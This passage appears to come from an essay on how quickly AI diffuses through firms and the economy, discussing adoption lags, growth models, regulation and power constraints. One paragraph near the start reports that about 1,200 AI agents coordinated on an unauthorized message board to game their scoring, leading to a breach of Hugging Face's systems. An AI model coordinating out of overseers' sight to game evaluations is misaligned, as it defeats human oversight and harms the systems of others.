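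In *From Augmentation to Reconstruction*, Microsoft researchers Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues (2026) argue that the main obstacle is no longer what models can do. Most organizations use AI to speed up tasks in workflows designed for people, so a faster draft still waits for the same approval. Before companies give agents real authority, they need to be able to inspect what agents did, recover from failures and settle who is liable. Established companies can afford to rebuild their workflows but have little reason to disrupt their own business, while new companies have the motive but less money. Rothschild and colleagues expect a new competitor to force the change eventually, but they support this with illustrations rather than measurements.

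Barres and colleagues recount that in July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board to game the way they were scored, which led to a breach of the AI company Hugging Face's systems. The agents showed the kind of coordination that reorganizing a company would require, but the incident also gave managers a good reason to keep approving agents' work themselves.

Human approval could also limit output more as agents do more work. Johnston and colleagues cite research on coding tools by Demirer and colleagues, who found that large gains on individual tasks may raise final output much less because people still have to do the later steps.

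### Why software is ahead

AI has spread especially fast in software, as both explanations predict. Programs are digital, a computer can test them, and developers can split the work into separate pieces. Models can also learn from a huge amount of existing code. These features make AI better at programming and also easier to adopt, since programmers already keep their work in files that an agent can read and change. Many programmers can also try a new tool without asking a regulator or a professional body. Comparing programmers with doctors therefore doesn't show whether faster adoption in medicine requires better AI or changes in hospitals.

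Comparing people in the same occupation at different companies is more useful. For the average engineer on a business plan outside OpenAI, Codex produced 26.8% of the text generated by ChatGPT and Codex, while at OpenAI that share had passed 90% by March. Among legal staff outside OpenAI, the share was 1.9%. At OpenAI, departments such as legal and recruiting barely used Codex in January, but it produced about 20% of their text by early April and about 75% within another month.

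Johnston and colleagues argue that people with access to the same model would use it in similar ways if ability were all that mattered. The large differences in use suggest that much of the delay outside OpenAI comes from the organizations, which counts against Patel's claim that slow diffusion is only an excuse. Departments at OpenAI switched in about four months, which shows how short the delay can be. But AI is unusually easy to adopt at OpenAI, where workers know the models well and face no limits on use. The tools also improved during those months. The figures don't include agents from other companies, which outside lawyers may be using.

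Agents' limited ability still explains some of the delay, even within software. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) describes companies whose agents performed poorly on proprietary material and could not take in enough relevant information at once. Company knowledge was also scattered, which was a separate obstacle. One company with a single cloud platform and few old systems ran several agents together in production, but people still had to judge whether the results made sense. Agents have more trouble deciding what a program should do and how to structure it, because that work draws on knowledge spread across more people and documents and has fewer automatic tests to catch mistakes.

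## Growth models, regulation and physical limits

Output per person in the richest economies has grown by about 2% a year for some 150 years, and neither electricity nor computers raised that rate for long. If AI follows this pattern, it will help continue the trend without changing it. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider this record a good guide to most new technologies, including fusion reactors, but not to AI that can do most or all of the work people do.

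### Labor as an accumulable input

The argument is that AI able to replace workers would turn labor into an accumulable input, meaning one that can be increased by reinvesting output. A company can spend its profits on more machines, but this doesn't increase the number of people available to run them, so each extra machine adds less than the last. Electric motors and computers made workers more productive without removing this limit. If chips and robots can replace workers, a company can buy more of both and use some of what they produce to pay for the next batch.

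Davidson (2021) had already made this argument at length in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* He defined explosive growth as growth of gross world product above 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. He argues that for most of the past 10,000 years, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again. Growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred more to reach 3%. From about 1880, people in developed countries had fewer children as they became richer, which broke the loop. AI workers could restore it, because more output would pay for more of them.

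The ancient figures behind this history are very uncertain, and most papers on long-run growth describe a single jump around the Industrial Revolution instead of a steady acceleration. Davidson also cites a survey in which every expert saw a 90% chance that growth per person would average under 5% a year until 2100, though the survey did not prompt them to consider advanced AI.

Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth could become explosive even without new ideas, if AI workers are cheap enough. In their simplest model, growth exceeds 30% a year when the computing needed to replace one worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output saved and invested. They estimate this cost at $15,000, based on 2023 chip prices and a common estimate of the brain's computing power, so an ordinary saving rate of about 20% would be enough. If the brain does ten times as much computing,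 the cost rises to $150,000 and the required saving rate to 100%. At the rate chip prices were falling, the cost would return to $15,000 in about eight years. These estimates leave out the cost of robots.

"Explosive Growth from AI Automation: A Review of the Arguments" considers nine objections and judges each of them unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Because several could still turn out to be right, it concludes more cautiously that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, given AI that can do nearly all economic tasks.

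Both works assume that such AI exists, and neither measures how fast firms would adopt it. Erdil and Besiroglu find that a lag of a few years between investing in AI and having it work lowers growth only slightly, but their model covers only delays in building AI and leaves out managers' hesitation to buy it. A very large payoff would give firms a strong reason to adopt AI quickly, which could shorten the diffusion lag, but the models assume this response.

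### What partial automation would add

Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate what would happen if AI could do most tasks but not all of them. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one task can replace another. When it is low, the scarcest task limits output, as a shortage of electricians holds up a building site however many carpenters are free. If a share f of tasks stays unautomated, output rises by a factor of

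f^((1−ρ)/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ.

Suppose a tenth of tasks stay unautomated and σ is 0.5. Then ρ is −1, the exponent is −2, and output rises 100-fold, the product of two tenfold gains. One comes from the automated tasks no longer being scarce. The other comes from workers moving to the remaining tenth of tasks, which then gets ten times as much labor. If nobody changed jobs, output would rise only tenfold, so the full gain requires an enormous amount of retraining.

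The formula also assumes unlimited input on the automated tasks. If AI supplied only ten times the work people used to put into each automated task, output in the same example would rise tenfold. A hundred times the work would raise it about 53-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million human-equivalent workers, fewer than the American labor force.

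The rise happens once, so its effect on yearly growth depends on how long it takes. The table applies the formula to four cases and leaves out growth from other causes.

| Tasks not automated (f) | Elasticity (σ) | Total rise in output | Average growth if it takes 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1/2 | 100-fold | 58% | 26% | 12% |
| 10% | 1/3 | 32-fold | 41% | 19% | 9% |
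| 25% | 1/2 | 16-fold | 32% | 15% | 7% |
| 25% | 1/3 | 8-fold | 23% | 11% | 5% |

A 100-fold rise averages 30% a year only if it is complete within about 17.5 years, and an eightfold rise only if it is complete within about eight. At the forty-year pace of electrification, none of these cases averages close to 30%. The 100-fold rise would average 12% a year, though sustaining even that for four decades would be far outside modern experience. The formula's growth rates depend on how quickly AI diffuses, so it can't be used to argue that AI will diffuse quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that the gains could be spread over a long period.

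Average growth rates don't show when the growth comes, however. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the last tasks to be automated add the most, because automating them removes the last bottlenecks. If AI took over an equal number of tasks every year for 40 years in the 100-fold case, output would grow by about 5% in the first year and 50% in the last, so explosive growth would arrive despite slow diffusion. But diffusion often slows as it reaches the hardest cases. If AI instead took over an equal share of the *remaining* tasks each year, growth would stay at 12% throughout. The timing of growth therefore depends heavily on how fast the final stages go, and figures on chatbot use in 2026 provide very little evidence about that.

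The result is also sensitive to σ, for which the evidence is indirect. Erdil and Besiroglu draw on estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the American economy, but these measure how easily capital replaces labor, not how easily one task replaces another. They consider σ = 1/3 with a quarter of tasks unautomated a pessimistic case, though less far-fetched if AI remains so unreliable that people must keep supervising it.

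### Regulation

Laws could also require humans to keep doing some tasks after AI becomes able to do them. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, where imperfect agreements do not stop proliferation, more than the regulation of nuclear power. AI would be worth far more than nuclear power, and a country that refused it might face rivals with an overwhelming military advantage.

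Erdil and Besiroglu cite Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology from spreading abroad. Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but from the 1780s to the 1840s people smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers. By the 1840s the bans looked futile, and Britain repealed them. Erdil and Besiroglu expect limits on training large AI models to fail in a similar way, because better software keeps reducing the computing power developers need.

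This is good evidence that a country can't keep a valuable technology from its rivals forever, but much weaker evidence about rules on its domestic use. A law might require a doctor to approve every treatment or a judge to decide every case. Smuggling and cheaper training wouldn't get around such a law, since a regulator could check whether a licensed person had signed. The malpractice liability that Narayanan and Kapoor describe has a similar effect.

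In the formula, a sign-off rule adds to the share of tasks that stays unautomated. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that if people had to keep doing a quarter of all tasks and σ were about 1/3, this could plausibly block explosive growth, but they doubt the numbers will be that unfavorable. Sign-off rules can also loosen without being repealed, for example if one doctor approves a hundred AI-written treatment plans in the time it once took to write five. Pressure to relax a rule will grow with the amount of money it costs.

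The economist Benjamin Jones also raised regulation as a possible limit on AI-driven growth in a 2021 review of Davidson's report. The economist Tyler Cowen emphasizes that institutions themselves are slow. If he is right, removing a rule would have a limited effect, because the ministry or university it applied to would still take years to change how it works.

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth. They allow that it may delay AI's economic impact, and doubt only that the delay would keep growth at historical rates for several decades. Their conclusion does not settle how long the diffusion lag will be, and a ten-year delay would lengthen it considerably. In the 100-fold case, if the rise would otherwise have taken ten years, such a delay would reduce average annual growth from 58% to 26%.

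Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, replies that countries would compete for the new industry. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build in a neighboring one, and if the United States banned them, China might not. This argument is convincing for factories, which can sell from a distance, but less so for hospitals, schools and courts, which people mostly need where they live. Regulation could therefore leave a country with very fast growth in manufacturing and much slower change in the services that employ most of its workers.

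### From cheap thinking to cheap machines

Even without regulation, AI that could do any amount of thinking would still need buildings and equipment. In the growth model from Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, unlimited cognitive labor raises output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay the same. A fourfold rise could sustain 30% annual growth for just over five years, or average 7% a year over 20 years. Any further growth would have to come from better technology or more physical capital, both of which AI could help to produce.

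Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that the planet has room for output to rise roughly 100-fold, even with no gains in efficiency. Built-up land covers about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometers of habitable land, and they estimate that sunlight could supply around a thousand times the energy people now use. A 100-fold rise is enough for explosive growth if the move to full automation takes 20 years or less.

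It is harder to judge whether people could build quickly enough than whether there is enough land. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the world's physical capital would have to grow by about 30% a year. They compare this with China, whose economy sustained growth of around 10% a year and reached about 15% at its peak. They think AI could help to double that peak rate. But China was catching up with richer countries and could copy existing equipment, while an AI-driven economy would also have to work out how to build and run new kinds of factories.

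They also make a cruder estimate from history. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the agricultural era, and one major bottleneck, slowing population growth, appeared in that time. A statistical rule of thumb gives a 40% chance that another will appear before growth speeds up tenfold. They settle on a much lower probability, partly because today's returns to labor and capital are well above the level their model needs.

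Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes how the physical expansion might begin. At first, AI would direct human workers, who might wear cameras and microphones so that it could watch and advise them. AI might also reorganize whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar guess that individual workers would become about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and that twice as many people would do manual work once AI had taken over office jobs. Together, these changes would raise physical output about tenfold.

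The tenfold figure is larger than the fourfold limit because it also counts better-run firms and people moving into manual jobs. It is also less reliable, because the threefold gain for firms comes from closing the gap between average firms and the best ones. That gap exists today even though average firms could copy the best, and closing it would require the kind of reorganization that has been slow in the past. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that the speed would depend on regulation and on how well people adapt.

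In their second stage, robots build more robots. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that it could double in about one year with abundant AI labor. One of their methods starts from American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced about half the value of its physical capital. That suggests a doubling time of two years if all of the output became new capital, and they expect better management by AI to shorten this to a year or less.

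Binder reaches a similar figure with much more detailed data. He uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to calculate the fastest rate at which a fully automated economy could reproduce itself. Physical output would double in about a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. An economy that reinvested only half of its output would double every 20 months. Binder assumes no new technology beyond AI and robots that can do all the work, but he does assume a departure from today's pattern, in which people consume about four-fifths of what they produce.

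These rates apply to an economy that has already automated. Binder also models the transition to automation, starting from today's factories, and finds that total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. Robot makers would have to compete for scarce machine tools, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first.

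Binder calls a few years of diffusion "a rounding error" beside the uncertainty over whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable if the question is when an industrial explosion will happen, but it does not show that the lag after AGI arrives will be only a few years. He bases that claim on the comparison with skilled immigrants and on the early adoption of generative AI. His tables are strong evidence that machines could reproduce quickly once companies decided to build them, but they don't cover how long companies would take to decide.

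### Electricity and chips in 2026

Data center construction is a useful test of how fast physical investment can go when companies are trying to hurry. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the largest technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and were expected to spend 75% more in 2026. Even so, the agency projects that data centers' electricity use will take five years to double, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030. Its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 gives a similar figure of about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

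In Binder's model, *all* electricity generation doubles in four years, from a base more than thirty times as large. His scenario assumes that AGI exists and that investors redirect much of the economy toward it, so current projections don't refute it. But they show that very large budgets have not yet removed the delays.

Companies plan to grow much faster. Morales (2026) reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that 93 large AI sites have a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, and identifies power grids as a tighter constraint than chips. Projects totaling more than 2,500 gigawatts were waiting for grid connections worldwide, according to PV Tech's *Electricity demand to grow rapidly in ‘new era’ for energy, says IEA*, though that total includes solar farms and batteries as well as data centers. To meet rising demand, the world would have to increase its yearly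 grid spending by 50% by 2030, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*.

Developers can avoid the queue by building private power plants, but the equipment is scarce too. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of the agency's findings, puts the wait at five years for a gas turbine, two to three years for a transformer and one to two years for high-end memory. Developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of generation at data centers, but only 5.6 gigawatts is under construction. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) also lists advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a finished AI chip, as a bottleneck.

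These shortages matter less for AI use in the next few years than the electricity figures alone suggest. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten each year, so companies can get much more work from the same power supply. An ordinary chatbot request now uses very little energy, but agents and video generation can use hundreds or thousands of times more per request, and agents would do most of the work of reorganizing companies. A shortage of power or memory could therefore limit how intensively people use AI even while the number of users keeps rising.

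Waits of one to five years are short compared with the 17.5 years over which a 100-fold rise would still count as explosive. They would matter more if they recurred at every doubling, which depends on how quickly suppliers expand. So far, manufacturers of turbines, transformers and memory have been cautious, enlarging existing factories modestly and planning few new ones. A turbine factory is a bad investment if the AI boom ends before it opens, and its owners must decide whether to build it before they can know how much AI will be worth.
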